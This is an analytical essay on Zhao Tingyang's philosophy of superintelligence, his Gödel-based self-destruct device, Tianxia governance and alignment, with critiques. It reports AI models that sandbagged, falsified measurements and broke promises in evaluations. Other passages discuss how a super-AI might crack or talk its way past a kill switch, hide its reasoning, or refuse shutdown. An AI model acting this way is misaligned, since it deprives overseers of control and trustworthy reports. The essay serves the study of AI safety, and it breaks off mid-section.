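# Zhao Tingyang on superintelligence and the end of human subjectivity

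## Who Zhao Tingyang is and what he means by a subject

Zhao Tingyang (赵汀阳, born 1961) is a Chinese philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing. He is best known for his theory of Tianxia, or "all under heaven", a proposal for a world political order that excludes no one. Since the late 2010s he has also written about artificial intelligence. He argues that a self-conscious AI would end humans' position as the only beings who make the rules of their world, and that this would be a loss even if the AI were kind to them.

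He came to AI from general philosophy. Born in Guangdong, he studied at Renmin University and at the Academy. He published *On Possible Lives* in 1994 and his first book on Tianxia in 2005, and was a visiting lecturer at Harvard in the spring of 2013. The Harvard-Yenching Institute's *Zhao Tingyang* page lists his interests as political philosophy, ontology (the study of what exists and in what way) and ethics. In 2018–19 he held a fellowship at the China Center of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Berggruen Institute's *Tingyang Zhao* profile lists him as a senior fellow of its research institute at Peking University. He wrote one of his essays on AI in reply to questions from the Berggruen Institute.

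English readers had early access to Zhao's views on AI through a translation. *The Bostrom of China?*, an issue of Jeff Ding's newsletter on Chinese AI policy, covers only Zhao's 2018 essay. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay. The title compares Zhao with Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had made the topic known in the West.

Zhao's writings on AI overlap a good deal, and the later books take in earlier essays. The main ones are these:

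- 2018: an essay on near-term and long-term worries. The near-term ones are a paradox about self-driving cars, unemployment, the estrangement of people from one another, and AI weapons. The long-term one is superintelligence.
- 2021: a chapter in English, open access from the publisher Springer, on technological progress as a gamble. Zhao sets out his history of the modern subject there.
- 2022: *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*, a book of 155 pages from the Commercial Press in Beijing. As the reviewer Xuejian Zhou, in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, explains, the myth is the coming of a super-AI that upsets the human position, and the elegy is for the humans.
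- 2026: a revised Chinese edition with a new main title, *When AI Thinks Independently*. Chen Xue of the newspaper *Guangming Daily* interviewed Zhao about it. A copy of the interview, dated 10 October 2026, is 中国军网's *未来，AI能否获得主体性进而真正超过人类？* (roughly, "In future, can AI gain subjectivity and truly surpass humans?", on the site China Military Online).
- 2026: the English translation. Zhao (2026), in *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities*, sorts nine essays into six from before ChatGPT and three from the years since.

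The dates of Zhao's texts matter because when he writes of "current AI" in 2021, his example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go.

### Subjects and human beings

Zhao follows other philosophers in using "subject" to mean a being that has a will of its own, judges for itself, and can make or change the rules it lives by. "Subjectivity" is the standing and capacities of such a being. It does not refer to matters of opinion, as "subjective" does in everyday English.

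In the interview on 中国军网 he put the capacities as a sum:

subjectivity = self-consciousness + systematic knowledge + creativity + reflexivity

For Zhao, self-consciousness means knowing who one is and having an independent free will and free choice. Knowledge is systematic if one can explain, infer and prove things within it. Reflexivity is the ability to ask whether any system of knowledge, including one's own, is itself reasonable. A chess player who can prove that a position is lost has systematic knowledge of chess. If she asks whether the rules make for a good game, she is using reflexivity, and inventing a better game would also take creativity. The formula does not specify whether these capacities come in degrees, or what to call a being that has only some of them.

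Being a subject is not quite the same as being human. Zhao discusses what it means to be human in the 2021 chapter, starting with two old ways of defining a human being. The Greeks looked for an essence and found it in reason. Zhao doubts that this works, because humans have a greater aptitude for reason than animals but regularly act against it. Animals seem to avoid risk better than people do, and they are also more consistent about what they want. Human greed often leaves people stuck between options, like the donkey in the fable that starves between two equal piles of hay.

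Confucius defined the human by relations. A member of the species is human in the full sense if and only if he or she recognises other people as human. Zhao accepts that this definition is circular and compares it to modern axiomatic systems, in which basic concepts such as point and line get their meaning only from the axioms that connect them. He adds that Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence has the same relational form, since a machine passes if the person talking to it takes it for a human. The likeness is looser than he suggests, because the Confucian definition requires the candidate to recognise others, whereas a machine could pass Turing's test without recognising anyone.

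Zhao settles on two marks of being human, though he does not claim they make a perfect definition. One is *ren*, or humaneness, which he takes here as treating other humans as human. The other is rational reflection on one's own actions, values and thoughts. The 2026 formula includes the second mark, as reflexivity, but not *ren*. This is understandable, because the formula has to fit machines as well as people, but it means that on Zhao's account something could be a complete subject without treating anyone else as one.

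### The self-defined human

Zhao's account of how humans came to think of themselves as the makers of rules begins in the Middle Ages, with monks and scholars who wanted to understand God. This required understanding what God had made, so they studied plants, animals, monsters and stars. But the most remarkable of God's creatures was the human being, so anyone who carried this study through would end up studying humans above all. Zhao credits the Italian scholar Petrarch (1304–1374) with seeing this first. Once human self-reflection was at the centre of knowledge, everything else became an object of human thought, and so religious inquiry led to people who would push religion aside.

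Philosophers then developed a theory of this new position, and Zhao names Descartes, Berkeley, Hobbes and Kant. Descartes found that the one thing he could not doubt was that he was thinking. Kant held that people give themselves the moral law through their own reason, and that the mind supplies the basic form in which nature appears to us. In Zhao's summary, these philosophers made the human being an autonomous agent and therefore the legislator of the world.

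From this Zhao derives what he calls the "self-defined human". A subject with its own will and thought is free of God's control, so it may also reshape itself and decide what a human being is to be. Each person is then their own starting point, and history, society and other people's opinions can neither explain nor bind them. If everyone may choose a concept of the human, Zhao expects everyone to choose the "best" one, meaning the one with every superior ability. He thinks this leads almost inevitably to gene editing and AI as soon as the technology exists.

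He sees the same wish in milder forms long before that. Education came first, as an attempt to turn natural humans into enlightened ones, and he counts it among humanity's great achievements. Eugenics came next. He also places feminism, gay marriage and the transgender movement on this line, and tells of a European man who changed his birth date from 1949 to 1969 on a job application because he identified with younger people. Zhao says it doesn't matter whether the story is true, because he is interested in the man's reasoning. This grouping is hard to accept as it stands, because most of what feminists have asked for is equal treatment for women as they are, which doesn't require anyone to redefine what she is.

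The philosophical part is also rough. Hobbes was a materialist who held that every act of will has a necessary cause, so he is an odd founder for a doctrine of free self-creation. The last step, from "each may choose" to "each will choose the most capable version", needs a premise about what people want. The idea of self-definition does not supply one, since someone free to define herself might choose to be a Carmelite nun.

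AI also fits the story less well than gene editing does, because an engineer who builds a machine that proves theorems isn't remaking a human being, as a parent who edits an embryo is. Zhao treats both technologies as attempts to make a new kind of human, in body and in mind, but a company can want the theorem prover for ordinary commercial reasons. In the interview he gives a simpler explanation, which accounts for the building of AI without relying on Petrarch. He says that nothing can hold back technologies that save people effort or give them pleasure, and that the practical motive is greed and the intellectual one is the wish to conquer the infinite.

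This history explains what humans would stand to lose. If people came to be the world's legislator over some centuries, they can also stop being it, and Zhao thinks the reasoning by which they reached that position could lead them out of it. Medieval faith produced the thinkers who ended its dominance, and the modern subject, wishing to become something higher, may likewise produce the beings who end its own. Zhao also draws cartoons. In one printed with the interview, titled *Descartes Machine*, a robot says, "I am the mind, you are the flesh."

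### Ontological events and the three grades of AI

Chen Xue asked Zhao whether AI might be another false alarm, since trains, aircraft and nuclear weapons all frightened people when they were new. He replied that this time the wolf really has come, because AI is an "ontological event", meaning that it changes the way things exist or the structure of what exists. He said such events cluster in the early days of civilisation, and gave language, tools, agriculture and institutions as examples. He ranks language as the greatest of them because it created a world of ideas that goes beyond natural existence. Language made it possible to have laws and numbers, which are not physical objects. He considers AI the other great ontological event because human intelligence is trying to create a second intelligence that did not exist before.

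In the 2021 chapter, Zhao distinguishes a technological upgrade, which improves what a thing can do, from an existential upgrade, which turns one type of being into a more advanced type. Most inventions, such as a faster train, are technological upgrades. Similarly, many fish and reptiles have evolved to function almost perfectly without becoming a more advanced type of being.

Zhao's term "ontological event" is ambiguous because he applies it both to agriculture, which enormously changed how humans lived but added no new kind of being to the world, and to the AI he has in mind, which would add one. A reader can therefore agree that present-day AI is an ontological event in the way farming was and still doubt that a second kind of subject will ever appear.

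Zhao thinks that whether a subject appears depends on which of three grades of AI people build. Specialised AI divides labour among systems, with one for mathematics, say, and others for programming or engineering, and each can become extremely strong in its own field. General AI would be able to do everything, but Zhao defines it as the ability to manage other abilities, interpreting them and making them work together. He says it does not exist yet, and thinks it would need a large language model, a world model (a system that learns how its surroundings behave) and a "large model of consciousness". By this definition a language model is only one of three components, though many people would already call today's chatbots general because one system can write code and draft a contract.

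Zhao uses "super-AI" for superintelligence, meaning an AI that has become an independent subject. He guesses that its sign would be "meta-intelligence", meaning reflexivity and creativity. According to Zhou's description of the 2022 book, super-AI must be more capable than general AI and have self-consciousness. In the 2026 interview, Zhao defines it only by its being a subject.

This is far from the usual English meaning of superintelligence, which is a system far better than humans at nearly every mental task, whether or not it has a will of its own. On Zhao's scale, a machine could outdo every living mathematician and still be specialised AI, so no test score can show that superintelligence in his sense has arrived. His definition also explains why he sees the danger in self-consciousness and is fairly relaxed about ability.

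### Tianxia and shengsheng

Zhao uses two Chinese concepts in everything he writes on technology. He turns to the first, Tianxia, because he thinks the modern subject has a political flaw. In his view, modern thought made a god of both humanity as a whole and each individual, but what is reasonable for each person can be disastrous for everyone together. Since moderns take the individual as the unit of value, they put the individual's reasons first.

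In ancient China, tianxia meant the whole world under heaven. Zhao has rebuilt it as a plan for a world in which the largest political unit is the world itself, so that no country or people is an outsider. Its members would put reducing the harm they do one another ahead of getting the most for themselves. He offers it as an alternative to Kant's "perpetual peace", and in *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us from Global Chaos?* he presents it as urgently needed, saying that the world is moving past failed states towards a failed world order. Critics reply that he idealises the old concept and is vague about how a modern version would work.

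The second concept, *shengsheng* (生生, literally "life" written twice), comes from the *Book of Changes*, the ancient Chinese classic of divination and philosophy. Zhao reads it as the principle that life must be able to continue. He holds that humans need both this kind of reason, whose goal is survival, and scientific reason, whose goals are truth and whatever is technically feasible. In the interview, he points out that the last of the book's sixty-four hexagrams is named "not yet completed", and he reads the book as an inquiry into how things can go on for ever.

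He finds the same thought in the old word for making, *zuo* (作), which covers inventions of every kind, from fishing nets to political systems. In the most common reading, its earliest written form shows someone making a shirt collar. Zhao admits that this is possible but prefers to see a foot pressing a farm tool into the soil, because a farmer's work makes something grow and so makes a future. As he understands the ancient texts, people invented things in order to go on living, and he concludes that nobody may make something that would end life.

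## The argument of 2018 to 2022: self-consciousness, not ability, is the danger

Zhao (2019), in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?*, put his position in a single sentence: the danger of AI will come "from its self-consciousness rather than its capacity". His essays and book of 2018 to 2022 support it with an argument in four steps:

1. Machines have always surpassed people at the tasks people built them for, and humans can control any machine that lacks self-consciousness. Greater ability therefore doesn't make a machine a threat.
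2. Technological upgrades don't by themselves add up to an existential upgrade. A computer won't begin to reflect on its own program just because it gets more powerful.
3. A machine that did gain reflexivity, perhaps through a universal language of its own, could rewrite its program and society's rules.
4. That machine would then be the rule-maker. Humans would lose their "existential sovereignty", meaning the power to decide the terms of their own existence, and they would lose it even under a kind ruler.

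### Machines without self-consciousness

In the 2021 chapter, Zhao calls AlphaGo Zero nothing more than an interesting robot, even though it can beat anyone at Go. He regards self-driving cars and AI doctors as tools, and a robot that could do many jobs as a new source of labour. He thinks the fear of being outdone by machines is misplaced, because people build them for that purpose. In his view, humans are the most dangerous creatures on earth because free will and self-awareness make them capable of any evil, and only an AI with both capacities could be more dangerous.

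The chapter also describes dangers that do not require a self-conscious machine, which is a problem for this view. Zhao writes that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons keep humanity under threat of annihilation, and that wars over longer life and higher intelligence may destroy humanity before any super-AI does. He also fears that an AI which supplied every service would leave people with no need of one another. Zhao answers that the danger lies in the social and political effects of technology. This is fair, but it narrows his claim to the point that an unconscious machine will not turn on people of its own accord.

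The best-known argument about AI risk holds that a machine can be dangerous without self-consciousness. Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any final goal gives a capable system reason to keep running, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example in *Human Compatible* (2019) of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently able robot has a reason to prevent that, whether or not it feels anything. Russell concludes that competence matters and consciousness doesn't, which is the reverse of Zhao's view. A machine can also be lethal without becoming humanity's rival. Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, treats AI as only a small part of automation technology and still thinks it could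 destroy people.

Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5, tested before its release in 2025, sometimes did badly on purpose so that nobody would remove capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. It also gave auditors falsified measurements and broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools. It deceived less often than an earlier model, o3, and the goals that the testers wrote into its instructions made a large difference. This last finding is the most damaging to Zhao's argument, because a system that resists correction to pursue a goal someone else gave it doesn't need a will of its own.

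Zhao could reasonably reply that the trouble starts just where machines begin to model themselves. Russell's robot has to represent itself as something that people can switch off, and a model that fails a test on purpose must have some idea of what its testers will do next, so both have a thin kind of reflexivity. OpenAI found that by the end of capability-focused training, models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about their situation that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

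This reply would require Zhao to give up much of what he means by self-consciousness, because a self-model of this sort comes in degrees and doesn't require free will. The self-model also seems to have emerged from ordinary training, which is a problem for his next step.

### The analogy with Gödel

A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of step-by-step computation: a device that reads and writes symbols one at a time, following a fixed table of rules. Given enough memory, it can run any ordinary computer program. Zhao holds that no algorithm, however powerful, can change the machine's preset rules on its own. His name for a machine that could reflect on its program and rewrite it at will is a "super-Turing machine". (Computer scientists use similar terms for something else, a hypothetical device that computes what no Turing machine can.)

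Zhao argues by analogy with a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system for arithmetic consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a machine can derive its theorems one by one. Zhao says the system could go on this way without ever producing a statement about itself, and that Gödel had to force it to. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that statements about what the system can prove became statements about numbers. He then built a sentence G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If the system is consistent, it cannot prove G, and so G is true. Zhao calls the system's failure to reflect on itself without help "mathematical inertness". He infers that Turing machines have a matching "technological inertness" and won't become self-aware unless scientists implant the capacity.

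Gödel added nothing to arithmetic, since G was a sentence about whole numbers before anyone found it. A program that lists the theorems of standard arithmetic will eventually print, in numerical form, "if this system is consistent, then G", without understanding that the line is about the system that produced it. Simple self-reference is also easy to achieve, and any competent programmer can write a program that prints its own text. So Zhao needs a further premise, that producing a statement about oneself is different from understanding it. This premise is plausible, but it doesn't come from Gödel.

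Rewriting one's own rules is also less exotic than Zhao suggests. Ren Xiaoming (任晓明) and Li Xi (李熙), in *自我升级智能体的逻辑与认知问题* (roughly, "Logical and cognitive problems of self-upgrading agents"), discuss the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change serves its goal. They consider such agents a big step towards real self-consciousness but credit them only with "functional consciousness". Zhao could agree, since the machine judges each rewrite by a goal its designer gave it and never evaluates whether that goal is good. In that case, though, the barrier is that algorithms don't question their goals, and their inability to change their rules is no longer part of the argument.

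His example of fish and reptiles that never made an existential upgrade also weakens his argument. He admits that how such an upgrade happens is an enigma, yet it happened in the line that led to humans without anyone implanting it. Developers of language models don't program abilities one at a time either. They train a model on text, reward good results and then find out what it can do. These points don't refute Zhao's weaker claim that more computing power doesn't guarantee self-consciousness. But human evolution is evidence against his stronger claim that self-consciousness will appear only if somebody puts it there. He states that claim cautiously, as the more reasonable assumption, and leaves the technical question to scientists.

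### The last decimal of pi

Zhao's clearest illustration of a closed machine mind uses pi. A Turing machine can work out the ten-thousandth decimal, but if it is asked for the last one, "it will go on calculating forever without any hesitation". He expects it to do the same with the liar paradox ("this sentence is a lie"). Humans can't resolve such problems either, but they can put them aside in what he calls a "do not consider" zone.

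A current chatbot replies in a sentence or two that pi has no last decimal, because it is irrational and its digits never end. Since the chatbot runs on ordinary computers, a Turing machine with enough memory could give the same reply. Zhao's machine runs forever because he has imagined a program that can only search for a final digit. Turing did prove that no single program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop, but a program can still settle many individual cases, including whether a search for pi's last digit would stop.

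Zhao left himself a way out: the machine could answer if humans had put the correct answer in its database beforehand. Chatbots have indeed read many times that pi is irrational. This works less well for a number with no such fame, such as √2 + ∛3. A chatbot can show that it has no last decimal either. Suppose the sum were a fraction *r*. Then (*r* − √2)³ = 3, and multiplying this out gives

√2 = (*r*³ + 6*r* − 3) / (3*r*² + 2)

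which would make √2 a fraction, and it isn't one. Here the program reasons about the question and never starts the endless calculation. Newer systems can also abandon a method that isn't working. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, evaluates its intermediate results on long tasks and changes strategy when it finds the current one wanting.

Zhao's account fits AlphaGo, which, as he says, is efficient because Go is closed. But it confuses two kinds of closure. Although a computer carries out every step of a chatbot's work by rule, the chatbot isn't necessarily limited to a fixed list of topics or methods, or unable to point out that a question has no answer.

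He had his own reason to expect this. In the same chapter he says that natural language can reflect on itself, since people write dictionaries and grammars in it. He also says that a machine that answered questions with human-level thought would deserve recognition as a thinking species. He has since conceded some points about large language models.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2021 Zhao expected that AI would one day answer questions about Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. He said this would be "mere computation", because humans had already contributed the thinking. Andrew Wiles had proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, so a machine could look up the proof, but nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

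On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the work. He started with an easier version of the problem, then moved to a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

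So humans did contribute thinking, as Zhao said they would have. But Wiles also relied on decades of other people's work, and nobody calls his proof mere computation for that reason. Although the phrase fits the checking of this proof, in which a program applies known rules line by line, it poorly describes the discovery, because in 167 years nobody had a procedure for finding the proof. Claude does compute at the level of the chip. But if that ruled out thinking, no digital machine could ever think, and Zhao would have little reason to worry about one becoming a subject.

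Zhao could still discount the proof somewhat. Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since his student days, so Claude did not pick it, and a proof in Lean follows rules that mathematicians already accept. One can prove an old conjecture without inventing new rules or questioning the old ones, so the proof need not involve creativity or reflexivity in Zhao's sense. He could also object that the proof doesn't explain the result. Romero (2026) notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, so people know that the hypothesis is true without knowing why. Zhao was right to forecast that AI would reach this level of ability, but "thinking without reflexivity" would have been a better name for it than "mere computation".

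### From its own program to everyone's rules

The third step starts from Zhao's view that a machine able only to execute commands has no means of discussing them. In 2019 he wrote that if such a machine invented an all-purpose language, equal in capacity to human natural language, it "could do anything it would". According to Zhou's account of the 2022 book, the machine could use the new language to reinterpret, reconstruct and redefine every system of programs. If it also had free will, it could alter its own programs and society's norms to meet its needs or maximize its advantage.

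It isn't clear why the machine would have to invent a language when it could learn Chinese or English. The larger gap in the argument is that a machine able to rewrite its own principles could not necessarily rewrite other people's rules. A prisoner can revise all her principles without changing a single law, because changing other people's rules takes either their consent or the means to override them. Similarly, a self-conscious machine with only the abilities of a pocket calculator would pose little danger. Even on Zhao's own argument, then, the danger comes from self-consciousness and great ability together, and he contrasts the two too sharply.

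### Life under a kind ruler

Zhao uses the creation story as a metaphor to explain why building such a machine is reckless. God made humans with self-awareness and free will like his own, and so could no longer control what they thought or did. This did not endanger him, because his power was infinitely greater than theirs and he would always remain above them. Humans who made a free and self-aware AI would be making something stronger than themselves, which Zhao calls a "self-negating risk".

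Parents also create free beings who may surpass them, and few people regard that as self-negation. Zhao's case differs because a child grows up to join a community of equals and help make its rules, while the superintelligence he imagines would be stronger than all the existing members combined.

Zhao thinks the loss would come however the machine behaved. Even if it were a benevolent protector, people would have created their own overlord, and they could subsist but would be "spiritually bereft". Ding, in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, reports that Zhao views superintelligence as an existential risk, a phrase most English readers associate with extinction, but the loss he describes could occur with everyone alive, healthy and well looked after. An engineer who made sure that a super-AI would always be kind to humans would have dealt with the risk of extinction but not with this loss. The political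 philosopher Philip Pettit similarly argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time.

It is less clear that such people would be spiritually bereft. Medieval Christians believed that a wiser and stronger ruler had made the law they lived under, and many found their lives full of meaning. Zhao himself dates the human claim to legislate for the world from the end of that period, so the "self-defined human" would lose a position that earlier people never thought they had. He could reply that God left medieval Christians to run their own towns and that a super-AI might not. But then the harm would depend on how much the ruler interferes, and Zhao says it doesn't matter how the AI treats people.

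Other Chinese philosophers doubt that a second kind of mind must end human rule-making. Cheng (2019), in *From A Man-Machine Relationship to Inter Human Relations*, published in the same journal issue as Zhao's paper, argues that human supremacy is not self-evident. He thinks humans could avoid replacement by evolving further, living in parallel with robots or fusing with them. Wang and Ma, in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and AI could live in harmony. They have a point against Zhao, because humans could lose their monopoly on making rules and still make some, just as small countries pass their own laws next door to large ones.

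Cooperation in game theory usually depends on each side being able to reward or punish the other. In 1751 David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak in body and mind ever to make anyone feel their resentment. He thought humans would owe them gentle treatment but not justice, and that the creatures could hold no property except what humans allowed. Humans might be in the same position under a kind super-AI, keeping their parliaments and courts only as long as the AI chose to leave them alone. This would depend on how far the AI's power exceeded theirs and whether other AIs could restrain it.

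Yang Qingfeng (杨庆峰, 2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (roughly, "Reflections on the continuity theory of AI and an ontological analysis"), proposes a contract between humans and superintelligence. He reasons that the two have no inherent need to harm each other and that each develops better through contact with the other. He also thinks Zhao's term "existential upgrade" is too mild for superintelligence and prefers "existential leap", after Kierkegaard's leap of faith. Yang says people may have no choice but to trust such a being unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. This is hard to reconcile with a contract, because people in that position would have no way to hold the superintelligence to its terms.

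## What he proposed for safety, and why he rejects giving AI human values

Zhao's own safeguards do not depend on a super-AI keeping its word. In the 2021 chapter he lists four minimum conditions for humans and a super-AI to coexist:

1. Humans and AI must not compete for the means of survival, above all energy. Both need an almost infinite supply, from highly efficient solar power or stable nuclear fusion.
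2. Humans must keep technical control. If the AI tries to change or delete its programming, a built-in program destroys it.
3. People must allow for the failure of that program. An AI that can reflect on itself may find a way to crack it. It may also go mad and destroy itself at a time when humans can no longer live without it.
4. The only sure method is to prohibit all-capable AI that can reflect on itself. Humans can control AI only if its intelligence is "flawed".

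The later items on Zhao's list undermine the earlier ones. He concedes that the self-destruct program isn't enough, then proposes banning the being it was meant to make safe. His later call for specialised AI takes this ban only as its starting point.

The energy condition is weak because, as Zhao himself writes in the chapter, power, status and prestige lose their value when everyone has them. A super-AI that wanted to be in charge would therefore compete with humans even if electricity were free. It might also never have enough electricity if it could always use more for computation. Xia (2025), in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes nearly the reverse. He would keep humans and machines apart, for example by putting the machines in deserts, and have humans produce the machines' electricity. This gives the machines a reason to keep humans alive, but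 only until they learn to produce electricity themselves.

### The Gödel bomb

Zhao calls the self-destruct program a "Gödelian Program Detonator". Any attempt to alter the AI's program or remove the detonator sets it off. Zhao wants it to have a structure like Gödel's self-referring sentence, so that even an AI able to reflect on itself could not get round it. He argues that this is possible because Gödel proved that every system has unresolvable loopholes. He admits that the detonator is a "philosophical fancy" and says its purpose is to show that AI needs an Achilles' heel.

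Gödel's theorem doesn't provide one, because a sentence that a formal system can't prove has no bearing on whether a program can delete a file. A related theorem is even a problem for the detonator. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will behave in some given way. A detonator can easily check that certain files are unchanged, but it cannot reliably tell whether a new program the AI has written on another computer is a harmless tool or a copy of the AI without the bomb. It could forbid all new programs, but then the AI would be useless for programming.

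A super-AI wouldn't need to touch the bomb if it could persuade an engineer to disarm it. The bomb also endangers its owners. Because any tampering sets it off, an enemy or a blackmailer could use it to shut down a system that runs hospitals and power grids. It would also go off if the AI revised its own rules, and the ability to do that is part of what makes something a subject in Zhao's sense. An AI that knew this would have good reason to hide its thinking.

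Yang (2025) writes in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* that the proposer of the "Gödel bomb" has abandoned it. The bomb is almost certainly Zhao's, since Ding found a "self-destruction bomb" in the 2018 essay and the 2021 chapter names the device after Gödel. We can only infer why Zhao dropped it, but the third condition on his list contains two good reasons, that the AI might crack the program and that humans might not survive the bomb going off.

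In place of the bomb, Yang would have a superintelligence take "humans as ends" as its supreme principle. If people ordered it to shut down, it would do so without trying to talk them out of it or copying itself elsewhere. The phrase comes from Kant, but his rule protects every rational being, including the one who acts, and he used it to argue against suicide. A superintelligence that was a subject could therefore cite him to justify refusing to shut down. It could also ask which humans it should treat as ends if a thief ordered it to shut down while patients in intensive care depended on it. Under a later Fudan University report by Yang and colleagues (2026), the system would suspend such conflicts for humans to discuss and decide, but a superintelligence would have to accept that arrangement too.

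### A limit on technology and an authority to enforce it

Zhao argues from *shengsheng*, his principle that life must be able to continue, that nobody should develop any technology capable of destroying the species or civilisation. He considers doing so an irrational gamble with the future itself. There is a good case for this view, because an extinct species cannot learn from its mistake or benefit from the technology.

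As a rule for AI, though, the limit is both too broad and too narrow. If "capable of destroying the species" covers what people could do with a tool, the limit would rule out some very able AI with no self-consciousness, which Zhao considers safe. For example, the computer scientist Andrew Yao warned at a Tsinghua University forum in June 2025 that AI's successes in biology could also help someone create "mirror life", hypothetical synthetic organisms that might be catastrophic. Scientists writing in *Science* had called for a worldwide pause on research into such organisms (Li, 2025). The limit is too narrow because a kind super-AI that kept everyone alive and well would not break it, although Zhao thinks humans would lose their existential sovereignty under such an AI. To forbid that AI, he would have to count self-rule as part of what must continue.

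Zhao doesn't expect ethics to hold back a technology once money, technical skill and political power are behind it. The conflict he sees between individual and collective reason also applies to states. Suppose two states would both rather have no super-AI in the world than have one each. Each would most like to be the only one with a super-AI and least like to be the only one without. Each is then better off building one whatever the other does, so both build, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Zhao holds that no existing form of public choice, including democracy, solves this problem. He therefore wants a global constitution and a Tianxia system with the power to enforce it against companies and states.

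One of its constitutional principles is what he calls "Confucian improvement". Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Zhao demands that it make everybody better off. Writing *u* for how well off person *i* is before the change and *u′* for afterwards:

Pareto: *u′ᵢ* ≥ *uᵢ* for everyone, and *u′ᵢ* > *uᵢ* for at least one person

Confucian: *u′ᵢ* > *uᵢ* for everyone

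This standard is attractive for sharing the gains from AI but awkward for banning it. The owners of the leading AI company could say that a ban fails the test because it leaves them worse off. Zhao could answer that they gain from survival like everyone else, but they would accept this only if they already agreed with him about the danger.

Enforcement would also be difficult, because inspectors can count computer chips and measure what a system can do, but nobody has an accepted test for free will. In practice the authority would probably have to limit computing power or ability, which Zhao says are not the source of the danger. Like Zhao, Bostrom (2018) looked to global governance to control dangerous technology. He argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that stabilising civilisation may take much stronger global governance and preventive policing, and he discussed the mass surveillance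 this could require. Zhao gives more detail about the principles of his world order than about how it would be policed.

Critics of Tianxia have mostly asked who would be at its centre. William Callahan, a scholar of international relations, argued in *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008) that Zhao's system would bring a new hegemony, an updated version of imperial China's hierarchy. The Chinese historian Ge Zhaoguang objects that the historical tianxia distinguished sharply between inside and outside and between Chinese and barbarians. Zhou, a sympathetic reviewer, explains that Zhao means the system to belong to no particular country, but says only that it would "hopefully" work in practice. In the 2021 chapter, Zhao fears that a small group will hold on to power by controlling advanced technology. That fear also applies to his own proposal, because a world authority with the final say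 over AI would be well placed to become that group.

### Three difficulties with implanted values

Many researchers hope to make AI safe by shaping its goals, an approach known as alignment. The Chinese engineers Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also recommended it in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, proposing strict limits on such a system's basic values and the adoption of human ones. Zhao thinks this is the most dubious kind of AI research. He does not object to a robot that looks or sounds human, but he argues that giving a machine a human inner life makes it dangerous, and he sees three difficulties.

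The first is that human values conflict, so an AI that learns one set will oppose or even despise people who hold another. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to write one moral code into a machine, but alignment researchers have other options. Stuart Russell, as Xia summarises him, proposes a machine that aims only to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them from what people do. Such a machine can satisfy those preferences without sharing them.

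Uncertainty about what its user wants also gives the machine a reason to let people stop it, as Russell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose the machine estimates that a plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 4 on average (7 minus 3). If the machine lets the user veto the plan first, and he vetoes only bad plans, the average rises to 7. The advantage disappears once the machine is certain what he wants, and it can turn into a loss if he often vetoes good plans. The method also leaves open whose preferences should prevail when people disagree, so it only partly answers Zhao's objection.

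Zhao also objects that an AI with emotions and values would make human conflicts worse. The many wars people have fought over religion and ideology give this some support, and an AI that took sides would be a powerful ally. But values also restrain people. Zhao cites the ancient Confucian thinker Xunzi, who saw ethics as a set of reasonable rules for dividing things among greedy people, and Zhao counts treating others as human among the marks of being human. An AI could learn those values as well as the ones that lead to wars.

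Finally, Zhao argues that a free super-AI would regard a moral code that served humans at its own expense as a virus and delete it. This assumes that the AI has interests separate from the values its makers gave it, and Zhao doesn't explain where those interests would come from. An agent normally judges a change to its values by the values it already has. A mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about them, even if it gave her more free time. A super-AI would have the same kind of reason to keep its concern for humans if that concern were among its deepest aims and not a rule added on top of them.

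Zhao could reply that a reflexive mind can question even its deepest aims, and that people sometimes abandon the morality they grew up with. That is true, so nobody can guarantee that implanted values would last, but it does not show that a super-AI would "most likely" remove them. An AI that resented a moral code would also presumably resent explosives more, so the argument would count more heavily against the Gödel bomb.

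### The Monkey King and the mind without desire

If a super-AI does appear, Zhao says, people can only hope that it has no emotions or values. He argues that a mind with preferences also has prejudices and will want power in order to act on them. Evil ideas are unlikely to arise in a mind to which everything is the same. He compares such a mind to Buddha-nature and to a line in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, "I have lost myself". He takes the lost "myself" to be desire, emotion and value, and the remaining "I" to be pure mind.

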